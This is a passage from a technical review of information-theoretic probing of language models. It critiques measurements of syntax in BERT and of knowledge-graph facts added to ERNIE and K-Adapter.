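Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and took each model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. In ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information absent from the word vectors remains accessible in much deeper layers, and that the decline is in information the word vectors already provided. Conditioning did not change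 the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

The result still depends on the family of probes. In an earlier example, the length of a city's name and a vector that only marks capitals determined the country only in combination. Plotting length against capital status puts Paris and Lyon at opposite corners of a square and Rome and Milan at the other two. No straight line separates the countries in this diagonal arrangement, so linear conditional probing would measure no information added by the vector.

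Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is how well one can predict the property from simple features of the input, the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the whole input, and the headroom is the distance between them. A probe's score then becomes

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and then changed the kind of data they received. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain from conditional probing fell with it, from 0.58 to 0.31. The networks still recovered about 95% of the headroom, so the smaller gain did not show that the representation had got worse.

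Garg also re-examined the claim of Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Counts of short letter sequences in the names alone predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. For world and US places, the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the letter-count score and perfect prediction. These percentages are approximate because Garg had to assume that perfect prediction was achievable. For places in New York City, the letter counts reached an R² of 0.33, while the published probes reached 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The New York names contain boroughs and street numbers, so these probes provide no clear evidence that the models represent a map of the city.

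Knowledge graphs raise the same problem. A probe may correctly assign a city it wasn't trained on to France because the name looks French, and even an untrained network preserves the spelling. Testing on new entities rules out memorisation by the probe, but not this shortcut.

### The choice of predictor family

Researchers disagreed about which probe to use before they had a theory of usable information. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio favoured linear probes because a network has to make information linearly separable for its own final layer. Hewitt and Liang wanted simple probes that could not learn the task by themselves. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) and Hou and Sachan preferred powerful probes because weak ones underestimate mutual information.

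*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with connecting these positions by splitting a probe's cross-entropy in the same way that gives the classifier bound. Those who want to measure MI try to remove the part due to the probe's error, but if two models both preserve their input, that is the only part that can differ between them.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that studying only linearly encoded information is arbitrary. Research on the board game Othello supports them. Garg found that a linear probe on a network trained on Othello moves identified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. Assuming that every disc keeps the colour it had when placed gives 80%. Other researchers then relabelled the squares as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and a linear probe reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but a linear probe could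 not extract that information accurately when the squares were labelled black or white.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, without claiming that any family is correct. A low score therefore counts against that hypothesis, not against every form of encoding. Description length depends less on the probe's size, as the ten settings for ELMo showed, but researchers still have to choose a type of probe.

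*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) argues that the model's own architecture should determine the choice of probe, which should have the same form as a component that processes the vectors inside the model. The paper uses an attention head, the only component of a transformer that has access to several words at once. The probe has new weights, trained so that the attention between words picks out the edges of the sentence's parse tree. The paper estimates that English sentences carry 31.2 bits about their trees on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, and far less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted at most 23 bits, so its arbitrary restriction missed at least 5 bits that an attention head could extract.

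This makes the choice less arbitrary, but one still has to choose the component. A vector in a middle layer passes through many heads and layers, which together can extract more than one head can. A probe with the same architecture as the whole remaining network, but freely trained weights, might be powerful enough to bring back the original problem with MI.

Another difficulty is that the new weights show what a head of this form could extract, whereas the model's own heads have fixed weights. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's actual heads, none produced attention that strongly resembled parse trees, although several heads might do so jointly. Using a part of the model as the reader avoids the need for new weights. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a linear probe at each layer with the model's own output matrix, which needs no further training. Where the probe recovers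 more, the layer holds information that the output matrix doesn't yet express. In early layers, though, the output matrix probably underestimates what the model can extract, because the model would normally process those vectors through all its later layers first.

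## Measurements against grammatical structure

Two early studies estimated the mutual information (MI) between BERT's vectors and grammar. Grammar was a convenient external structure because linguists had already annotated large collections of sentences, called treebanks. A treebank labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and represents each sentence as a dependency tree. In the tree, every word but one has an edge to another word, its head, and a label on the edge names the relation. In "greed can blind love", the head of "love" is "blind" and the label is "direct object".

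### Control functions and gain

Many words have only one usual part of speech, so a vector that merely identifies the word already says a lot about the tag. In their 2020 study, Pimentel and colleagues wanted to know what BERT's vectors add to this. They compared each vector R with c(R), where c is a control function, meaning a function that removes from R whatever the researcher wants to discount. Their control functions first recover the word from its vector, then look up a vector for that word that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information that the control function removes:

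G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

This is the conditional mutual information I(T;R|c(R)), or the number of bits that BERT's vector adds to the context-free one.

If one word in ten in a text is ambiguous between two equally likely parts of speech and the rest have only one, knowing the word leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech. No representation can then have a gain above 0.1 bits, however well it captures the sentence.

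Pimentel and colleagues preferred this to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random tags. They pointed out that the best possible probe for such a task is a lookup table, so a researcher who prefers probes that fail at it is penalising memorisation, which people also need to learn the words of a language.

The study used multilingual BERT, a single model for many languages, with treebanks in eleven of them. The main control was fastText, whose context-free vectors come from a separate model for each language. Other controls gave each word a random vector that either stayed fixed or changed as the probe trained. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes that differed in depth, width and other settings. They kept the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The estimated gain is the control's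 cross-entropy minus BERT's.

### Results in eleven languages

The table gives the estimated gain of BERT over fastText in bits, with the share of the property's entropy in brackets. For dependency labels, the probe takes the vectors of a word and its head and predicts the relation between them.

| Language | Training words | Gain for parts of speech | Gain for dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
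| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
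| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

BERT carried more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages. In English, the part-of-speech tag has 3.61 bits of entropy, of which 0.39 remained given fastText's representations and 0.23 given BERT's. BERT carried more information about dependency labels, which depend more on context, in every language, but never by more than 12.2%.

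Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that parts of speech are a poor test because most words are hardly ambiguous. By their count, knowing the word leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech in English and 0.08 in Turkish. They warn that counts from a limited treebank underestimate this uncertainty, but even a perfect representation could probably add very little information in Turkish.

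### Why some gains are negative

By the data-processing inequality, c(R) cannot carry more information than R, so the true gain is never negative. But the estimate contains the errors of two probes. Each cross-entropy is the true conditional entropy plus that probe's error, which gives

estimated gain = true gain + error of the fastText probe − error of the BERT probe

In Turkish, the BERT probe's error must therefore exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training sets, which are too small for a probe to fully learn to recover the word from BERT's vector. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Marathi has a clearly positive gain with 3,000 training words, while Finnish has a negative one with more than 160,000. It may also matter that each language had its own fastText model, while all eleven shared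 one BERT model.

The same errors affect the positive gains, and the study's other controls show by how much. BERT's true gain is the same over fastText as over the fixed random vectors, because both controls give each word its own vector. Yet the estimated gain for English was 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.48 bits over the random vectors, and for Turkish it was −0.13 and 0.45 bits. The gaps between the two estimates, 0.32 bits for English and 0.58 for Turkish, come entirely from the probes, and both are larger than any part-of-speech gain in the table. A random vector is no help with a word the probe never saw in training, whereas fastText places similar words near each other. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how easily a probe can learn from the control vectors.

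Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied to Pimentel and colleagues in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, because the error of each is a difference between two probes' errors. Their proof assumes a perfectly random control, which carries no information about the tag, while the controls of Pimentel and colleagues preserve the word. They also trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and reported that the two criteria "highly agree", although the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They considered this good because measuring a single criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy gave similarly weak correlations of 0.06 to 0.18.

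A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell applied their Bayesian measure to four of the eleven languages. Multilingual BERT was again about as informative as fastText on parts of speech in Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The curves for dependency labels had not levelled off even with the full treebanks, so the 2020 gains for these labels probably depend on treebank size too.

### Turning a tree into vectors

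Tags and labels describe a tree piece by piece. Hou and Sachan wanted to measure information about the whole tree, but a tree is a discrete object and neural estimators work best with vectors. Their 2021 method, Bird's Eye, therefore first converts the tree into vectors with an existing technique called DeepWalk. DeepWalk takes 100 random walks of length 10 along the edges from each word in the tree. It treats these walks as sentences and trains word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, to predict which nodes occur next to each other. Each node gets a vector of 128 numbers, and nodes that are close in the tree tend to have similar vectors.

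If this embedding Z retains all the information in the graph, the MI between the word vectors X and Z equals the MI between X and the graph. Hou and Sachan tested whether Z retains it by training networks to predict, from two node vectors, whether an edge joins the nodes. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

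| Hidden layers | Syntax trees | Meaning graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

They took the high scores as evidence that the embeddings preserve the graphs. An AUC of 0.98 is still some way from full recovery. A typical sentence in their treebank has about 24 words and punctuation marks, with 23 edges and 253 pairs that have no edge. At 0.98, an average of about five of those 253 pairs rank above any given true edge.

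Hou and Sachan also used the linear model's failure to argue against simple probes, since the information was clearly there. That is fair, but their linear model was particularly limited because it adds a score for one node to a score for the other. It can give higher scores to nodes that have many edges, but it can't represent whether two nodes belong together.

### Rescaling the estimate

The next step is to estimate the MI between word vectors and node vectors with MINE, which trains a critic to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. Hou and Sachan trained it on one sentence at a time and made the mismatched pairs by shuffling the words within the sentence. They then rescaled the estimate, because trees and meaning graphs have different entropies:

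MIG = [Î(X;Z) − Î(N;Z)] / [Î(Z+ε;Z) − Î(N;Z)]

Here Î is an estimate of MI, and N is a random vector unrelated to the graph, so its true MI with Z is 0. The upper bound is the MI between the node vectors and themselves. Hou and Sachan treat this as infinite for continuous vectors, so they add a little noise, ε, to one copy. A MIG of 0 means that the word vectors do no better than random ones, and a MIG of 1 means that they do as well as the noisy copy of the node vectors.

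The experiments applied the method to BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). The syntax trees came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. The meaning graphs used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them, but leaves out articles, tense and plurals. An automatic aligner matched the nodes of the AMR graphs to words.

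MIG was high for syntax but fell in the upper layers, especially in BERT-large. It was lower for AMR and roughly constant across layers. Two sets of context-free vectors, GloVe and the bottom layer of ELMo, scored clearly lower than BERT on syntax but only slightly lower on AMR. Hou and Sachan concluded that BERT encodes much of the syntax and some of the meaning, and noted that earlier studies using classifiers had found the same.

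The true MI can't follow this pattern. If every BERT vector is unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assumed, each one determines the node vector, so the true ratio would be at least 1 at every layer. The decline in BERT's upper layers therefore suggests that the relation is harder for the critic to learn there. GloVe's lower score is different because GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which loses information about the tree.

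### Noise in part of the graph

A high MIG doesn't show which parts of the tree BERT encodes. For this, Hou and Sachan proposed Worm's Eye, which adds noise to the vectors of some nodes, such as all plural nouns or all words at either end of a subject edge. If Z′ is the embedding with this noise, the score is

MIL = 1 − [Î(X;Z′) − Î(N;Z)] / [Î(X;Z) − Î(N;Z)]

MIL is 0 if the noise makes no difference and 1 if it destroys all the information that BERT's vectors share with the graph. Among five parts of speech, singular proper nouns scored highest and plural nouns lowest. The relation between a verb and its subject scored lowest of five relations, below prepositional modifiers, objects of prepositions, determiners and noun compounds. Hou and Sachan inferred that BERT encodes less of the structure around subjects.

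Adding noise to a verb because it has a subject also hides the verb's edges to its object and adverbs. MIL therefore measures information about the words at the ends of a relation, including all their other edges.

More recent evidence does agree about subjects. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which applies a linear map to the word vectors so that distances between words approximate distances in the syntax tree. Each relation was scored separately on sentences not used to train the probe. In BERT, the probe recovered objects better than subjects. Across BERT and four other models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, the usual distance between the two words in the sentence and the variety of head words explained most of the variation between relations. The low score for subjects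 in Worm's Eye may have a similar cause.

### Weaknesses of Bird's Eye

Hou and Sachan acknowledge that the embedding may lose some of the graph and that the estimator is hard to train. Working one sentence at a time also introduces an error, which they tried to keep small with a low learning rate. For simplicity, they dropped the directions and labels of the edges and left these to future work. This omission is serious for grammar because, without directions and labels, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same graph, with "bites" joined to both nouns.

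They held out no data, arguing that the goal is to find the critic with the highest value and that such a simple network doesn't need a separate test. But a critic's value on its training pairs isn't a lower bound on MI. The critic in their worked example can't have memorised most of the pairs, though, because it has about 29,000 weights and the treebank has about 920,000 words. Random vectors also gave an estimate below a thousandth of the upper bound, although this rules out memorisation only if each word kept the same random vector throughout training. Some overfitting could still distort comparisons between BERT-base and BERT-large, because BERT-large's longer vectors give the critic more weights to fit.

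The remaining problems are inferences from their description of the method. One is that the MIG depends on the amount of noise in the upper bound. Suppose each node had a single number, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put the upper bound at 3.3 bits, and noise of 0.01 would put it at 6.6. An estimate of 2 bits would then give a MIG of 60% in the first case and 30% in the second.

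The choice of upper bound affects the comparison between syntax and meaning, but not the ranking of layers for a single kind of graph, since those layers share the same one. In Hou and Sachan's test, node vectors with 10% noise kept 92% of the estimated information for syntax trees but 80% for AMR. With 50% noise, they kept 39% and 20%. Using the vectors with 50% noise as the upper bound would therefore nearly double the AMR score relative to the syntax score. The finding that BERT encodes syntax better than meaning depends partly on this choice.

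A deeper problem is that DeepWalk fits the node vectors separately for each sentence. This determines the vectors' positions relative to each other, but not the orientation of the whole set. If every sentence starts from new random values, two identical trees can get sets of vectors that differ by a rotation. The rotation doesn't affect the test of graph restoration, which compares two nodes from the same sentence, but it does affect the critic, which scores one word vector with one node vector. If the rotations are random, only the length of a single node vector carries information about the tree, and it carries very little.

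The software may instead have given the nth node of every sentence the same starting values. The sets would then point in similar directions, but a node's vector could also encode the word's position in the sentence. BERT's input includes positions, so its vectors could match the node vectors even if they encoded no syntax. In either case, an AUC of 0.98 for restoring graphs doesn't establish that the critic's estimate measures information about the graphs.

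The critic may also be too simple. Read literally, the paper's appendix describes a network that adds one weighted sum of the word vector to one weighted sum of the node vector, then applies a nonlinear function. Such a critic depends on only one direction in each vector, so it would miss almost every possible encoding of the structure.

### Later research on syntax

Nobody appears to have repeated either study on recent large language models. The closest successor is the 2022 work on attention-head probes, which estimated information about whole trees in bits, but again for older models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa).

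*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in language models published up to July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Probing has become less common. Studies that probed bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing by Yonatan Belinkov. Of the 147 studies in the review that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the middle layers most often gave the best results. Graichen and colleagues caution that positive results are easier to publish, and that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

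Researchers who probe newer models for syntax trees often use structural probes, without estimating MI. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, fits one to each layer of several large language models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an extension, the Polar Probe, that also predicts the direction and label of each edge, both of which Bird's Eye leaves out. However, *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still describes training a probe as estimating the MI between representations and a linguistic property.

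## Measurements of knowledge-graph facts added to BERT and RoBERTa

The fullest attempt to measure factual knowledge with mutual information (MI) is *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (2022), also circulated as *Understanding the Integration of Knowledge in Language Models with Graph Convolutions*. Hou and colleagues studied which facts two language models had absorbed from extra training on Wikidata. The larger model has about 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the study now matters more for its method than for its findings about these models.

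### ERNIE and K-Adapter

Both models were developed when researchers worried that language models learned too few facts from ordinary text. ERNIE, which Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from BERT. (Baidu gave a different model the same name.) A separate tool finds mentions of entities in Wikipedia sentences and links them to Wikidata entities, each of which already has a vector computed from its triples. During the extra training, some of these links are hidden, and ERNIE has to predict the right entity for each mention. It also merges the entity vectors with its own word vectors, so it still needs entity vectors after training.

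Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *K-Adapter*, froze RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, to avoid overwriting the knowledge already stored in it. They attached an adapter, a small extra network of about 42 million weights that takes RoBERTa's activations at three depths as input. They trained the adapter to identify the relation between two entities in a sentence, using 5.5 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts matched to Wikidata triples. The full model outputs RoBERTa's vector concatenated with the adapter's.

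Wang and colleagues also tested recall directly, using sentences such as "Simon Bowman was born in" followed by a blank. On facts from the collection that supplied the training sentences, RoBERTa's first answer was right 27.1% of the time and K-Adapter's 29.1%. On a second set of facts, RoBERTa scored 4.8% and K-Adapter 7.0%. BERT-large scored 33.9% and 12.1% without any added facts. The extra training seems to have taught the model some facts, but few that it could produce when prompted.

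### Integration and forgetting as changes in MI

Let x be an entity's vector before the extra training, h its vector afterwards, and g its local graph. Hou and colleagues define knowledge integration as the change from MI(x;g) to MI(h;g). If the two values are about equal, the model has failed to learn, which they call catastrophic remembering because they think old knowledge can block new knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when MI(h;x) is close to 0, so the new vector preserves almost nothing of the old one.

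Suppose a model gives Lyon and Milan the same vector, so its vectors carry 0.5 bits of information about the country. If extra training gives the two cities different vectors, the mutual information rises to 1 bit and the model has integrated 0.5 bits. It has forgotten nothing, because the four new vectors still determine the old ones.

Hou and colleagues built a probe called the Graph Convolution Simulator (GCS) to find out which facts the model had integrated, since subtracting one MI estimate from another would give only the total amount integrated. GCS imitates the step from x to h by combining each entity's representation with those of its neighbours in the graph, and records how much each neighbour contributes.

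### The theory behind the simulator

The theory stacks all N entity vectors into a table X with one row per entity. It then rewrites the table in terms of patterns that spread across the graph, much as Fourier analysis rewrites a sound as a set of frequencies. Let A be the matrix that has a 1 wherever two entities share an edge, and D the diagonal matrix that gives each entity's number of neighbours. The patterns are the eigenvectors, U, of

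L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and the transformed table is UᵀX. Multiplying by U turns it back into X.

Hou and colleagues prove that if MI(x;g) is less than MI(h;g), some neural network placed between this transform and its inverse can approximate the step from x to h to any desired accuracy. They then argue that the transform, its inverse and the network's activation functions leave MI unchanged because they are invertible, so any change in MI must occur in the network's linear layers. A linear layer applied to the transformed table amounts to a graph convolution, which updates each entity's vector using a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. They conclude that examining the weights in that sum will show which facts were added.

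### How the simulator works

GCS takes the old vectors and the graph as input. Its first layer multiplies each vector by a square matrix and applies an activation function. The vector keeps its length, which is 768 numbers for ERNIE and 1,024 for K-Adapter. The layer is meant to be invertible so that it can't change the MI.

The middle layer is the only one that uses the graph. For an entity i, it compares i with each of its neighbours and with i itself, and turns the comparisons into attention weights:

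a_ij = softmax over j of (Qx_i · Kx_j) / (t √d)

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors that reach this layer, Q and K are matrices that GCS learns, d is the length of Kx_j, and t is the temperature setting. The softmax makes each entity's weights positive and sum to 1. The layer then multiplies every vector by a third learned matrix, V, takes a weighted sum of the results, and applies another activation function. A final layer, again with a square matrix, produces the output.

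Training adjusts GCS to maximise the estimated MI between its output and the enhanced model's vectors h. The estimate uses the MINE formula of Belghazi and colleagues, with a critic trained at the same time. After training, Hou and colleagues count a triple as integrated if the weight on its edge is above 0.1. An entity's weight on itself measures how much of its old vector survives. If this weight is below 0.1, they count the entity as forgotten, and if it is above 0.9, they count it as a failure to learn.

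For example, the edge between Adam Smith and Kirkcaldy got a weight of 0.108 in K-Adapter, so his place of birth counts as integrated. The edge between the Mauna Kea Observatory and Hawaii got 0.060, and the edge between Barack Obama and his date of birth got about 7 × 10⁻³¹, so neither of those facts counts.

### Facts counted as integrated

By this criterion, each model integrated about 20% to 30% of its triples, with K-Adapter at 28.86%. The share differed greatly between relations. The next table covers six relations that each had about 135,000 sentences in K-Adapter's training corpus. Its percentages are shares of those sentences, not of distinct triples, which is why the overall figure is lower.

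| Relation | Share counted as integrated |
|---|---|
| Part of | 17.25% |
| Place of birth | 10.95% |
| Located in the administrative territorial entity | 6.13% |
| Country | 0.12% |
| Date of birth | under 0.01% |
| Date of death | under 0.01% |
| All relations in the corpus | 10.09% |

Hou and colleagues suggest that language models of this type handle time and numbers badly, and that relations with very many triples in Wikidata, such as "country", are harder to learn. They also found that K-Adapter did best on isolated facts. Of the edges between two entities with no other neighbours, 58.89% counted as integrated, compared with 24.00% of those between two well-connected entities. Popular entities were more often forgotten.

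They wanted to learn whether a larger corpus would help. The correlation between a triple's attention weight and its number of training sentences was −0.0055, and they concluded that simply collecting more text may not improve integration. But a correlation near zero rules out only a linear trend. The 28.86% of triples that were integrated account for just 10.09% of the sentences, so integrated triples averaged about a third as many sentences as triples overall. The conclusion also depends on how well the attention weights measure integration.

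### When both models give every entity its own vector

All of this theory assumes that MI rises. If the original and the enhanced model each give every entity a distinct vector, MI(x;g) and MI(h;g) both equal the entropy of the local graph. By the study's own definition, every such enhanced model has failed to learn, however it was trained. It also cannot have forgotten anything, because MI(h;x) is at its maximum, which is about 19.6 bits for the 781,275 entities in K-Adapter's graph if they are equally likely.

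So the theorem's premise is false for these models, unless they merge many entities with different names. Entities that share a name don't make the premise true for K-Adapter, since it and RoBERTa receive the same name. ERNIE could be an exception because it also receives a vector computed from the graph. If Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors, ERNIE could distinguish the two cities, which BERT can't do by name alone. The MI would then actually rise, but the additional information would come from ERNIE's input, not from anything it had learned.

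Even where the premise holds, the theorem provides little information about facts. If no two old vectors are the same, the new vectors are a function of the old ones, and a large enough network can approximate that function even if the new vectors are random numbers.

The same difficulty affects the training of GCS. If every entity puts all its weight on itself and the learned matrices are invertible, each entity's output determines h exactly, so the true MI between output and h is as high as it can be. A simulator that ignores the graph is therefore already optimal. If trained simulators still attend to neighbours, it must be because this helps a limited critic match outputs with vectors, or because of chance in training.

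That can still be informative. If the extra training moved Adam Smith's vector towards Kirkcaldy's old vector, attending to Kirkcaldy would make the new vector easier to predict, and a high weight would reflect a real change. But the weight is evidence about how easily one kind of critic can relate the vectors, which is closer to usable information than to MI. It would also miss a fact that K-Adapter stored in a form unrelated to Kirkcaldy's old vector. And it can't reveal a fact that RoBERTa already encoded, so a 28.86% share of integrated triples doesn't mean K-Adapter encodes only 28.86% of the triples.

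### Gaps in the proofs

The claim that the graph transform preserves MI has a separate flaw. The transform is invertible for the whole table, but MI(x;g) concerns one entity's row at a time, and the transform mixes rows. For example, suppose a graph has only two entities, Adam Smith and Kirkcaldy, joined by an edge, and their vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The transform replaces these with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so both become 0.71. Before the transform, a single row identified the entity, which gives 1 bit of information. Afterwards it no longer does, although the two rows together still determine the original table. The argument therefore doesn't show that all the change in MI happens in the linear layers.

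The claim that the outer layers of GCS are invertible also has a gap. A square matrix isn't always invertible. For example, the 2×2 matrix of ones sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1). Hou and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a small number ε from the diagonal. Their proof requires ε to be smaller than the matrix's smallest eigenvalue in absolute value. But if the matrix isn't invertible, that eigenvalue is 0 and no such ε exists, so the proof fails for the matrices it is meant to handle. Comparing ε with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue instead repairs the proof. In the example, subtracting 0.1 from the diagonal does give an invertible matrix. This gap matters much less than the false premise, because a matrix with random starting weights is almost always invertible anyway.

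### How the thresholds treat popular entities

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 are heuristic. With a threshold of 0.11 instead of 0.1, Adam Smith's birthplace would no longer count as integrated, and with a threshold of 0.05, the location of the Mauna Kea Observatory would count as integrated.

The temperature matters just as much. They set it to 0.1 to push weights towards 0 or 1, so that triples would fall into clear groups. If an entity has one neighbour whose comparison score is 0.5 below the entity's score with itself, a temperature of 1 gives the neighbour a weight of 0.38, and the fact counts as integrated. At 0.1, the same scores give it a weight of 0.007. One can't simply convert the published weights to another temperature, because GCS would learn different scores.

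A fixed threshold also disadvantages popular entities. Because an entity's weights sum to 1, at most nine of its neighbours can have weights above 0.1. If an entity has one neighbour and attends equally to that neighbour and itself, both weights are 0.5 and the fact counts as integrated. If it has 20 neighbours and attends equally to all of them and itself, every weight is 0.048, so none of its facts count as integrated and the entity counts as forgotten. An attention layer that had learned nothing would therefore tend to produce the same three patterns that Hou and colleagues reported for K-Adapter: isolated facts are integrated well, facts about popular entities are not, and popular entities are forgotten.

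For entities with a single neighbour, the two weights sum to 1, so "integrated" and "failed to learn" are complementary results of the same measurement. In K-Adapter, 58.89% of the isolated edges counted as integrated and 41.11% of the isolated entities counted as failures to learn, which add up to 100%.

Dilution among many neighbours might also explain part of the low figure for "country", but it can't explain the figure for dates. Even if an entity were connected to every other entity in the graph and spread its attention evenly, each neighbour would receive about one millionth, far more than 10⁻³¹. The old vectors of dates were evidently useless for predicting the new vectors of people. K-Adapter may have failed to learn dates, or it may have stored them in a way that doesn't resemble RoBERTa's vectors for date strings. Prompting the model for birth dates could distinguish these explanations.

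The results on forgetting are the least convincing. GCS classed 34.97% of K-Adapter's entities as catastrophically forgotten, but RoBERTa's weights were frozen, so nothing in it could have been erased, and its vector is still part of the complete model's output. The vectors in this analysis had 1,024 numbers, half the length of the combined output, so they were presumably either the adapter's part alone or a compressed version of both. An entity can look forgotten in such a vector while the complete model still has all the information RoBERTa had about it.

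GCS ignores edge labels, so it gives the edge between two entities a single weight even if several relations join them. The percentages for each relation come from grouping the edges by label afterwards.

### Comparisons with simpler probes

Several of the study's checks don't rely on the theory. In one, Hou and colleagues simulated learning. They computed entity vectors from the graph with DeepWalk, the method Bird's Eye had used for parse trees, and treated these as the enhanced model. They then added noise to the vectors to create a stand-in for the original model. More noise meant the enhanced model had "learned" more, and GCS correctly shifted weight from the entities to their neighbours as the noise grew.

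However, DeepWalk gives neighbours similar vectors, so averaging over neighbours is a good way to remove noise. The check shows that GCS can learn to do this, which is quite different from detecting facts in a language model. For this experiment, GCS was trained to minimise the distance between its output and the target vectors, so the check didn't test the MI objective.

On the real models, GCS put about 24% of the attention weight on neighbours for ERNIE and 31% for K-Adapter. Two simpler measures, the Euclidean distance between connected entities and a linear classifier that predicts edges, showed no integration in either model. Cosine similarity suggested that the models had lost knowledge. Hou and colleagues concluded from this that the simpler measures had failed. This assumes the models had integrated a fair number of facts, which was the question at issue.

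Their better objection to the linear classifier was that its labels were unstable. They randomly split the entities in half 100 times, each time training on one half and classifying the other. Fewer than 10% of the entities were consistently labeled as integrated, forgotten or not learned. A classifier with one hidden layer was more consistent, but they rejected it because a powerful probe might learn the task itself. GCS avoids variation between splits because it trains on the whole graph, or on one large sample of it for ERNIE. This consistency is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a bias such as the one against popular entities.

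### Retraining on the selected facts

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that used the GCS results to select data. Hou and colleagues kept only the sentences that matched triples counted as integrated, 561,687 of 5,565,478 (10.09%). They trained a new K-Adapter on these alone and fine-tuned it on two entity-typing tests, in which a model assigns types such as "person" or "organisation" to an entity in a sentence. For ERNIE, they kept only the vectors of the entities counted as integrated (the paper gives both 61.72% and 68.39% as their share of the total). If GCS had correctly identified what the models learned, dropping the rest should barely lower their scores.

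The table reports micro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also includes the scores that Wang and colleagues reported from their own runs and from earlier papers.

| Model | OpenEntity | FIGER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reported by Wang and colleagues | 73.56 | 71.63 |
| ERNIE, reported by Wang and colleagues | 75.56 | 73.39 |
| ERNIE, full data, Hou and colleagues | 73.19 | 71.13 |
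| ERNIE, selected data, Hou and colleagues | 74.62 | 70.60 |
| RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues | 76.23 | 77.83 |
| Adapter without added facts, Wang and colleagues | 76.17 | 77.90 |
| K-Adapter with facts, Wang and colleagues | 77.53 | 80.42 |
| K-Adapter, full data, Hou and colleagues | 75.94 | 76.69 |
| K-Adapter, selected data, Hou and colleagues | 75.95 | 76.59 |

K-Adapter's score did not drop on OpenEntity and fell by 0.10 points on FIGER, whose test set has only 563 examples. Taken at face value, these results suggest that nine tenths of the corpus was unnecessary.

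But comparison with the earlier scores weakens this conclusion considerably. All four K-Adapter scores from Hou and colleagues are lower than those Wang and colleagues got from plain RoBERTa and from an adapter not trained on the facts. If the added facts didn't help in these runs, discarding any 90% of them would do no harm. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different hardware settings and numerical precision, and Hou and colleagues say they didn't aim for the best possible scores. Still, nearly equal scores alone are weak evidence that GCS selected the right facts.

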